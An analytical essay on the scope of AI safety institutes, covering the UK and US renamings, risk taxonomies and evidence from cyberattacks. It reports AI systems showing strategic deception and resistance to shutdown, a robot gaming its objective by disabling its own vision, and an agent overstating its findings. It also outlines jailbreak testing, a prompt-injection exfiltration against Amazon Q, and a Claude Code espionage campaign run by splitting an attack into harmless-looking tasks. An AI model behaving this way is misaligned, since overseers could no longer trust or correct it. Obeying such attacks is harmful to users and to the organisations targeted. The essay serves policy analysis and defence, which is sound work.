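# Should AI safety institutes deal only with deliberate harm, or also with technical failure?

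## AI safety institutes and the dispute over their scope

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI systems, usually without any power to regulate them. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the United States set up its own that month inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Australia now has one too. The UK institute shares its methods with similar bodies through an international network, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a press release from DSIT, then the UK's science and technology ministry.

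The British and American governments both renamed their institutes in 2025, and their new descriptions of the institutes' work started an argument about what such bodies are for. AI can cause harm because someone misuses it deliberately, for example by using a chatbot to plan a poisoning or a cloned voice to empty a bank account. It can also cause harm through technical failure, when a system that people rely on does not do what they meant it to do. Critics accused the UK government of telling its institute to address deliberate misuse and ignore technical failure. Whether they were right matters, because arguing against a position that no government holds settles very little.

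### What the institutes do and what they cannot do

The institutes work mostly on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The term is imprecise. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the UK institute, acknowledges that the term is contested and also covers narrow systems, built for a single task, if their potential for harm is high.

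AI safety institutes mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are sets of chemistry or biology questions. In others, evaluators try to get past a system's safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and turning to a custom algorithm when plain requests failed. The evaluators report how well the safeguards hold, but they don't officially pass or fail the system.

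Some of the systems being tested are agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. NIST says agents automate complex tasks on a user's behalf and that developers increasingly build them on large AI models. Evaluators have to examine what an agent did on the computer as well as what it wrote.

In 2023 the UK government gave its institute three functions: to run evaluations, to do basic research on AI safety, and to share information among companies, officials, academics and other governments. The third mattered because developers knew far more about their systems than the officials who had to make policy on them, and competition law and trade secrets limited how much developers could tell even one another.

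The institutes mostly lack the power to compel companies. The UK institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies hand over their models under voluntary agreements, and the limits of that arrangement became clear in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The institute wrote in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said his testers were working on the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but added that a country that relies on other people's technology has to be clear-eyed about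 how long any such outcome will last.

An institute in this position has influence only through what it finds and whom it tells, so its scope matters more than that of a regulator with several other means of influence. If the institute does not look for a certain kind of harm, it has nothing to report about it.

### The UK institute's founding scope

The 2023 paper set a wide scope. The UK government gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms that could be "deliberate or accidental". Those harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic, and could affect one person or the whole world.

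The list of early evaluation priorities was more selective, and had four headings:

- **Dual-use capabilities**: whether a model could help a malicious person with cybercrime, with biological or chemical science, or with large disinformation campaigns.
- **Societal impacts**: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions.
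- **System safety and security**: how well safeguards stand up to people who try to break them.
- **Loss of control**: whether a system might act against its operators' intentions in a way that they cannot readily stop or correct. Here the institute was to look for abilities such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

That list omits ordinary unreliability. Suppose a hospital buys a system that misreads one scan in fifty. The harm is accidental and serious, so it fits the paper's definition of AI safety, but it fits none of the four headings unless bias causes the misreadings. Ministers wrote that the priorities would probably expand. But everyday malfunction was not among the first things the government asked the UK institute to test, which weakens the claim that the renaming of 2025 removed it from the institute's work.

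The government also used the word "security" in the 2023 paper, but there "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attackers who might, for example, steal a model or tamper with it. By 2025, ministers were using the word mainly to mean protecting the country from people using AI to cause harm.

### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the name of the UK's AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Within ten days, the government had explained the change in slightly different ways in the speech, a press release and a letter to Parliament.

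The press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, has the narrowest wording. The government tied the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as the development of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. In every example, a criminal or a hostile power causes the harm. But in the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start.

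In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists also wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He defended excluding bias and free speech from the institute's work by arguing that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and should not decide what counts as discrimination.

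Kyle (2025) gave his fullest reasons on 24 February, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body. Other parts of his department, he said, already dealt with bias, through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and with the safe adoption of AI across the economy, through work on "AI assurance" (methods of checking that a system is fit for its use). He argued that the institute should therefore concentrate on the most serious risks, and added that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous eighteen months. He also argued that the country could not take the economic opportunity AI offered unless it first dealt with the dangers.

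None of these reasons depends on whether anyone intended the harm. They support putting grave risks before lesser ones, leaving politically contested judgements to politicians, and not duplicating other officials' work. A power grid failure caused by a faulty model is a grave risk, and deciding that the grid has failed takes no political judgement. These reasons could therefore exclude such a case from the institute's work only if someone else were already handling it.

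Kyle also ended the letter with a passage that is hard to reconcile with a scope limited to misuse. He cited the International AI Safety Report of 2025, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He wrote that Britain could not ignore these risks as it deployed AI in its economy and critical infrastructure.

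### The American sequence

The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had for too long been used as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign AI systems for backdoors (hidden behaviour planted on purpose) and argue abroad against regulation that the US thought burdensome.

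On paper, the US change was sharper than the British one. According to Investing News Network, the earlier US institute's job was to develop standards for the transparency, robustness and reliability of AI models, which comes close to a mandate to address technical failure. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had spoken in 2024 of mitigating the risks of models and of watermarks to tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. Lutnick mentioned neither reliability nor loss of control. But MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for an advocacy group, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

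Lutnick's word "demonstrable" is an odd way to define the centre's scope, because it sets a standard of evidence without regard to intent. If an agent deletes the wrong database during a test, the tester has demonstrated a risk, even if no one intended harm. The word does seem to discourage speculation about future systems. In practice, Lutnick's examples guide the centre more than the word does, and they are mostly the work of attackers.

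By October 2026 the US centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, which he imposed by executive order; Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, reported on NASA's rush to comply. The centre's scope did not change. NIST's page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats Lutnick's list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

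The centre's staff have nonetheless worked on problems that can arise without an attacker. The same page has a research post on cheating in evaluations of AI agents, and a NIST listing includes the centre's guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The extent of this work is hard to judge from outside. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

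### The "clear perpetrator" description

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of Kyle's speech. The paper starts from a distinction that exists in English but not in Chinese, between safety, which concerns inherent faults, as in aviation or engineering, and security, which concerns attacks. It said the UK institute's new focus would be limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", a phrase that framed the dispute, and named biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

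They objected that this left out the risk that an AI system does not perform as expected. They wrote that AI had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that a malfunction in water management, electricity grids or financial markets, or on the battlefield, could be devastating. They compared the new focus to caring about an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane. They declined to argue about bias, calling the merits of the issue debatable. They told American policymakers that the US institute's name hardly mattered, so long as it kept working against both misuse and the technical risks inherent in AI systems.

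The Center's description was a fair reading of the press release but a poor account of government policy. Its list follows the release closely, but the Center added the phrase "clear perpetrator" and the claim that the focus would be "limited" to such harms, whereas the government had introduced its examples with "such as". Others also misread the announcement, in different ways. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025), from the trade news service MLex, treated the change as an expansion in which an institute that had been concerned with existential risks would now also watch for fraud and child abuse.

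Kyle's speech and letter contradict the Center and Meyer on loss of control, and so do the institute's later actions. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a post the AI Security Institute's staff wrote after the renaming, sets out a programme for both misuse and loss of control and advertises jobs in three teams. Safeguards Analysis works against misuse, while Control and Alignment deal with systems that may not share their operators' aims. Control researchers design and test safety measures meant to hold even if an AI system tries to subvert them, and Alignment researchers look for ways to make systems act as people intend. The institute's first grant fund after the renaming also covered the oversight and control of capable systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*.

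Ministers kept to this position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a question in Parliament, Narayan (2025) said that the institute's role was to build evidence on the risks that emerge when models behave in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that by October 2026 he wanted the institute to help respond to and contain agents that had gone wrong.

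So the Center's point about deception and resistance to shutdown misses, because Kyle had put that danger within the institute's scope on the very day the article appeared. Its point about malfunction does better. One could read Kyle's "from the models themselves" generously enough to take in a faulty controller in a water plant. I would not put much weight on that reading, because 

he was describing systems that act without people to direct them, and in the speech he went straight on to the loss of human control. The institute's staff, for their part, mentioned other "potentially destabilising effects" of AI in their post and then offered technical programmes only for misuse and loss of control. Everyday failure went to the assurance work in Kyle's department. That department no longer exists: in 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office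 and gave most of the rest to a business ministry, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

In 2025, Kyle removed bias and discrimination from the institute's evaluation priorities, which had included them in 2023. This was the clearest cut that year, and the Center chose not to contest it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that the removal risked leaving a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed.

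Neither Kyle nor Narayan defended a mandate limited strictly to deliberate harm, and the institute's staff did not work to one. Lutnick came nearest, but he only listed examples and gave no argument for excluding anything else. Such a mandate may have advocates elsewhere, but in this exchange it is mainly the critics' description of a policy that was broader than they thought. Kyle did exclude some technical failures. The UK institute's scope includes a model that deceives its operators, but not one that gets a patient's dose wrong when no deception or attacker is involved.

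## Harm with a perpetrator, technical failure and the cases between them

Most of the harms in the dispute over the institutes' scope fall into four groups, depending on whether anyone intended the harm and whether the AI system worked as designed.

| | The system worked as designed | The system did not work as designed |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone intended the harm** | A fraudster imitates a relative with a tool built to clone voices | A would-be poisoner talks a chatbot past its safeguards |
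| **Nobody intended the harm** | Trading programs from many firms, each following its own rules, cause a market crash together | A hospital system miscalculates a dose |

The top row is *harm with a perpetrator*, meaning harm that a person or group causes on purpose by using or attacking an AI system. The label applies whether or not the system worked. The miscalculated dose is a *technical failure*, meaning harm that nobody intended and that arises because a system does not do what its developer or user intended.

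The trading programs involved in the "flash crash" of 2010 fit neither definition. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, describes how stock-trading algorithms from a variety of companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, with no one in particular responsible. Each program may well have done what its owner wanted. The Center for AI Policy asked for an institute that works on both misuse and technical risks, but even that institute would have no obvious reason to study a crash of this kind.

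"As designed" needs some care, because a system can follow its instructions exactly and still do something nobody wanted. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, mention a robot whose objective is a room free of messes and which disables its own vision so that it never finds any. The robot met its objective as written, but this still counts as a technical failure because its developer wanted a clean room. "Anyone" means a person or a group of people, so harm that an agent causes on no one's orders has no perpetrator, however purposeful the agent looks.

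The Center's phrase "clear perpetrator" conflates having a perpetrator with having one whom somebody can identify. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people can anonymously use many of the tools for making fake images and audio. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quoted the passage in its summary of the report. A woman whose face appears in a forged picture may never learn who made it, but somebody made it on purpose, so the harm falls within even a mandate limited to deliberate harm. Police need to identify that person, but evaluators testing a model before its release don't, since no crime has taken place yet and they can only imagine the sort of person who might commit one.

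Cases are harder to classify when nobody can tell whether there was a perpetrator. If the control system in a water plant opens the wrong valve, engineers may need weeks to find out whether someone tampered with it. An institute that dealt only with deliberate harm would not know until the end of the investigation whether the case fell within its remit.

### Three possible scopes

Much of the argument becomes easier to follow with three possible mandates in view:

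- A **narrow scope** covers only harms with a perpetrator.
- A **security scope** covers those harms and loss of control, but not everyday unreliability.
- A **broad scope** covers harms with a perpetrator and technical failure of every serious kind.

Lutnick's list of tasks for the US centre comes closest to the narrow scope. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked to roughly the security scope since 2025, although its staff describe some of their research in wider terms. For instance, the institute describes its alignment research as the study of how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Read literally, that includes the miscalculated dose. Another research area, societal resilience, concerns the adoption of AI across critical sectors, where many failures could involve neither an attacker nor an AI that resists human control.

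The boundary between the security scope and the broad one depends heavily on how readily the operators can stop or correct a system. Suppose an agent deletes files that its user told it to keep. This is unreliability if the user can halt the agent and restore the files, but loss of control if the agent has copied itself elsewhere and carries on. Some agents fall between the two because someone could stop them in principle, but they do their damage before anyone notices. This boundary is a matter of degree, whereas the boundary of the narrow scope depends on whether someone intended the harm, even if that is often hard to establish.

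### Safety and security in engineering

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before chatbots existed. In aviation, safety work means enforcing standards for aircraft and procedures for flying them, while security work means screening passengers and reinforcing cockpit doors. Qi and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. They use "safety" to mean preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. They use "security" to mean protecting the system itself from people who want to damage or exploit it, for instance by stealing its training data or planting false examples there.

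The two fields also tend to assume different threats. Safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents, and security engineers assume an intelligent opponent. This changes the mathematics. If faults are accidental, engineers can estimate how often they occur and try to bring down the average harm:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[L(\theta, x)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the settings of the system that engineers can adjust, $x$ for a situation drawn from the ordinary run of situations $D$, and $L$ for the harm that results. Against an attacker the average is of little use, because the attacker picks the situation. The engineers have to bring down the worst harm that anything in the attacker's repertoire $A$ could cause:

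$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in A} \; L(\theta, x)$$

Suppose that one conversation in a million includes a phrasing that makes a chatbot give out dangerous instructions. Ordinary users would stumble on it about ten times in ten million conversations, but a criminal who has found it can use it every time. For the same reason, researchers often dismiss a defence once a single attack gets past it. Yet a cheap measure that a determined attacker can bypass may still prevent many accidents, and Qi and colleagues warn that people preoccupied with attackers may neglect such measures.

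This engineering distinction does not fit the ministers' use of "security" well. When a chatbot helps a poisoner, the harm falls on the outside world, so preventing it is a safety objective, but there is also an attacker, which makes the threat one of security. Both halves of the engineering definition class model theft as a security problem, whereas they conflict on bioweapons and fraud, the harms the UK government named when it renamed its institute. In the cloned voice case, nobody attacked the AI system. The meaning of "security" therefore does not settle what a security institute should do.

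There is some evidence that an organisation set up to deal with either deliberate harm or technical failure will overlook the other. According to Qi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk management framework for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. In 2022 Congress passed legislation requiring them to do so. Here a body concerned with accidents had overlooked attackers, whereas critics fear that the UK institute will overlook technical failure. This is one example, but a telling one, because both risks involved the same devices and patients and the omission still took years to repair.

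Qi and colleagues conclude that people who manage AI risk must explicitly take account of both deliberate harm and technical failure. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) similarly recommends a single framework in which testers look for accidental failures as well as openings for attack. Both papers are about managing AI risk as a whole, and several bodies could share that work. The papers are therefore good evidence that somebody should deal with technical failure, but they don't show that it has to be an AI safety institute.

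The Center for AI Policy is right that Chinese has a single term, *anquan*, for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues confirm this and add that the same is true of *bezopasnost* in Russian. They draw the point from nuclear diplomacy, where the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, since explaining how a country guards its weapons can reveal weaknesses in their protection. Its negotiators therefore had to specify which of the two they meant, especially in translation. Chinese and Russian officials can still draw the distinction, but because their languages use one word for both, the parties to an agreement on "AI safety" could have different ideas of what they had agreed to. Two examples are not enough to support the Center's larger claim that English is one of few languages to separate the two.

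### Where four classifications draw the line

Researchers who classify AI risks often use intention as well, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), a database run from MIT, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Where a risk was described in enough detail, they recorded whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. They coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with intent unclear in the rest, and attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people.

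These figures show only that earlier writers listed about as many accidents as attacks, which doesn't prove that accidents matter as much. The database does not capture likelihood or severity, and an entry counts the same whether the harm has happened many times or never.

Slattery and colleagues also define intention broadly. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even when an AI system is pursuing it. An agent that deceives its operators to finish a task can count as a source of intentional harm in their database, although no human wanted the result. Their figures for intentional risks therefore cover more than harm committed by criminals.

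In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) start from the usual division at the time between *misuse*, in which people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious, and *accident*, in which an AI system behaves in unintended ways. They object that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They add a third perspective, *structure*, for the way a technology changes the pressures on everyone. In one account of the First World War, tightly interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and all at once, which helped to start the war even though the trains ran as intended. AI might create similar pressure by making nuclear submarines easier to track, which would give even defensive states a reason to strike early in a crisis.

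Critch and Russell sort risks by who is accountable. If no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology, they call the risk *diffusion of responsibility*, as in the flash crash. If a group is accountable, they classify the risk by what the creators expected. The effects may be "bigger than expected" if the creators foresaw no major impact, or "worse than expected" if they foresaw an impact but no substantial danger. Creators who anticipated harm without intending it are guilty of *willful indifference*. The last two types cover intended harm, through weaponization by criminals and by states.

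Their questions are about the creators of a technology, which makes it hard to place an ordinary fraudster who uses a voice-cloning tool built by people who meant no harm. Critch and Russell clearly want to count him under criminal weaponization, which they describe as what happens when AI falls into the hands of people looking to cause trouble, but a strict reading of their questions would exclude him. An institute that tests companies' models would have to ask about users first.

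Bengio and colleagues use three categories in their 2026 report. *Malicious use* is when people intentionally cause harm with AI. *Malfunctions* are cases in which AI systems fail or operate outside their intended parameters, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Systemic risks* arise from widespread use of AI and include risks to labour markets and human autonomy.

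The four classifications treat deliberate harm fairly similarly but differ more on other harms. The table compares them on the harms relevant to the three scopes.

| Classification | Deliberate harm | Loss of control | Everyday unreliability | Harm from systems that worked, with nobody intending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structure |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponization | Depends on what the creators expected | Depends on what the creators expected | Often diffusion of responsibility |
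| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human cause, intentional | AI cause, intentional or not | AI cause, usually unintentional | No category of its own |

Loss of control and everyday unreliability fall into the same category, except in the database, where an AI system can have intentions of its own. The security scope separates them. Slattery and colleagues also separate them in a second, finer classification by type of harm, which has one entry for AI systems that pursue their own goals and another for AI systems that lack robustness, but both come under the heading of AI system safety, failures and limitations. Bengio and colleagues likewise list "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" together under malfunctions. Staff from the UK institute helped to provide the secretariat for that report, but its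 writers had full discretion over the content, so the grouping is not the institute's own opinion.

These classifications do not make the security scope incoherent. They mostly sort risks by cause, and a government may reasonably sort them by severity instead, as Kyle did when he told the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks. But severity alone would not be a reason to exclude a faulty model that could bring down a power grid.

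The 2026 report also separates bias from malfunction, which people on both sides of the argument about the UK institute have tended to treat as a single set of softer concerns that an institute must either keep or drop. The report narrowed its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition had covered, but it kept reliability.

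### Hard cases

Hidden instructions that hijack an agent are the easiest of the hard cases to classify. An attacker writes a command into a web page or email, and an agent that reads the text while working follows it. Qi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which this method made Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, produce links that sent the user's chat history to the attacker's server when clicked. All three scopes cover this harm because somebody planted the command, even though the user sees only a malfunctioning assistant.

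The underlying weakness is that the agent does not reliably distinguish the text it is reading from its user's instructions. This can cause harm without an attacker. For example, a company might ask an agent to summarise a guide to tidying up its servers, and the agent might read a line about deleting old folders and delete them. Nobody intended this, and if staff can easily stop the agent, only the broad scope covers it. An institute with a narrower mandate might still find the flaw, because testers looking for hijacks would examine the same behaviour.

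A safeguard that fails when a criminal tries to get past it is also covered whichever scope an institute adopts, because there is a perpetrator and the system has not worked as designed. Qi and colleagues argue that such failures are worth studying now because the safeguard was supposed to hold and more powerful models will have more harmful information to reveal. They are replying to critics, who sometimes object that the resulting answers are too naive to help anybody build a bomb. Legal responsibility may be less clear. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States a company with no safeguards could be liable for the harm that followed, while a company that used the best available ones might escape liability if users deliberately broke through them, but they stress that the law is unsettled.

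People also attack safeguards without meaning to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues point to casual users who feed a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Microsoft's Tay. If a bored teenager gets past a safeguard and the answer leads him to injure himself, no one intended the injury, so it counts as technical failure. Had he meant to hurt someone else, the same defect would have led to harm with a perpetrator. Testers cannot observe a user's motives, so a distinction based on intention, though clear enough as a definition, does little to help them decide what to test.

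An image tool that readily makes abusive pictures has no effective safeguard for a user to break. The perpetrator is the user who asks for the picture, and Bengio and colleagues place such images under malicious use, so the harm is within all three scopes. The developer decided earlier to release the tool without a filter, but its part is easy to miss because thousands of anonymous users may each take the last step. Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticised the division into misuse and accident for this sort of neglect of earlier causes. An institute with a narrow scope can avoid the same mistake, because its study of deliberate harm can include the choices of people who intended no harm.

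Critch and Russell explain what such an examination might recommend for a tool that describes photographs. The developer would add a second program that checks whether a picture is acceptable before the tool describes it, then scramble the combined code so that a hacker could not easily remove the check. In 2023, when they wrote, the rigorous methods of scrambling were still too inefficient to be practical. If an image tool returned an abusive picture to someone who had asked for a beach at sunset, the user would be blameless, and the case would be a technical failure that only an institute with the broad scope would deal with.

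The classifications disagree most about firms that knowingly deploy a faulty system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision, which commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors', and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. They disabled the brake on purpose but did not want anyone to die.

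Critch and Russell classify harm that a firm anticipates but goes ahead and causes as willful indifference, one step short of intended harm. Under the definition that Slattery and colleagues use, the same harm could count as intentional, because the firm expected it while pursuing profit. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about risks to human survival on the forum LessWrong, one participant placed negligent but unintended events between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

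Shah's point seems right, and it affects which cases the institutes would cover. Harm with a perpetrator requires someone to cause the harm on purpose, so a reckless firm falls outside the narrow scope, however much it deserves punishment. The security scope covers the firm only if the known fault could lead to loss of control, for example if a developer released a model that it knew resisted correction. Otherwise, only the broad scope covers it. Supporters of a narrow mandate could include reckless firms by counting recklessness as perpetration, but the institutes would then have to investigate what firms knew about ordinary defects, which would take them well into technical failure.

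When a chatbot harms a vulnerable user, there is usually no perpetrator either. In 2023 the UK government listed chatbots "encouraging harmful actions" among the societal harms that AI was already causing. If the developer meant the chatbot to comfort people and it encouraged someone to hurt himself, that is a technical failure, which the broad scope covers. The narrow scope would apply only if someone had built or steered the chatbot to do damage. The security scope would go further than the narrow one only if the chatbot's operators could not readily stop it.

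Sometimes, though, the chatbot will have done what its maker wanted. Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about an advice bot that performs well in a six-month trial and then becomes so popular that over half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often suggests getting some distance from sources of stress. One person who hears this might think about it and carry on, but when a whole group of friends hears it, they encourage one another to leave their jobs or studies. The trial missed this effect because it did not recruit groups of friends. The harm could occur without any single answer being faulty. The company wanted to give good advice and at that scale did not, so whether this is a technical failure depends on how generously one reads its intentions.

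The UK's AI Security Institute does related research on human influence, asking how AI systems could "be used to influence people's views" and reduce their autonomy. That wording fits deliberate manipulation better than a friendly product with bad effects, although much of the same research could apply to both.

Biased decisions can involve deliberate harm, technical failure or something in between. An employer who sets up a hiring system to reject women is a perpetrator, and on the definitions alone even the narrow scope would cover this case. A system that reads scans less accurately for some groups of patients is failing at the task its developer gave it, so it is a technical failure and falls under the broad scope. A third kind of system accurately reproduces past decisions, including their prejudice. Whether it has failed depends on whether its owner wanted it to reproduce those decisions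 or improve on them.

In another story, Critch and Russell imagine an algorithm that predicts whether a person is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom steal because they cannot find work, and the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. The arrests then seem to confirm the predictions. This can happen without any malfunction, so even the broad scope covers it only if the developer intended fair treatment.

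Kyle objected to work on bias on the grounds that scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination. This objection has some force for the arrest predictions, where people can agree on every number and still disagree about what is fair. It has much less force for the scans, because a tester can count the errors for each group of patients without deciding what is fair, just as she would count errors by hospital or type of machine. The instruction to the UK institute not to focus on bias covers both cases.

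## The argument for concentrating on deliberate harm

Neither Kyle nor Lutnick set out a complete argument for concentrating on deliberate harm. Their statements supply most of the parts, though, and the institutes' circumstances supply the rest. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. People who misuse AI on purpose could cause the gravest harm.
2. The state has secret intelligence, weapons expertise and legal authority that companies lack.
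3. Staff and money are scarce.
4. A mandate limited to crime and national security survives changes of government, while one that includes bias or freedom of speech does not.
5. Others will deal with unreliable AI.

The conclusion is that an AI safety institute should concentrate on harm with a perpetrator.

The first two premises are reasons to work on misuse, but not to exclude anything else. An institute with unlimited money could accept both and still study software that miscalculates doses. Any case for excluding technical failure has to rest on limited resources, politics, or the expectation that someone else will handle it.

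### Evidence from cyberattacks

Much of the public evidence on grave misuse concerns hacking, which researchers can simulate far more easily than an epidemic. In a test called The Last Ones, run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent attacks a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that the new Anthropic model finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

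AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May the staff had a newer version of the same model, which finished in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three. With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control equipment.

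Both simulations were easier to attack than a real network. The staff told the models to attack and gave them access. Nobody was defending the network, and the models were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The staff concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, poorly defended organisations once it was inside their networks. They could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

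They also estimate the length of the longest hacking tasks a model can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 they estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. In November 2025 they had estimated a doubling every eight months. The two newest models then beat both trends, but it is hard to tell by how much, because only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more and these models solve nearly all of them.

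Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* records the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair warning against predicting disaster from a test score, but it is less reassuring because attackers had been using such tools since at least the previous year.

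In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. A handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the attackers claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences and divided the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude Code then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In its shorter summary, Anthropic wrote that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

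These figures come from the company whose product the attackers used, and it could see only what they did with that product. The company also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. A more reliable agent would have served them better, so making AI more reliable does not always make it safer.

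The third case is recent and much less clear. On the night of 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British pensions and benefits, detected an intrusion and took several services offline. Two days later it confirmed that the cause was a deliberate attack (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). The disruption affected the online platform for Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people receive (LBC, *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack*). The platform returned the following Wednesday, though people making new claims still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. DWP kept making regular payments and found no evidence that it had lost customers' data.

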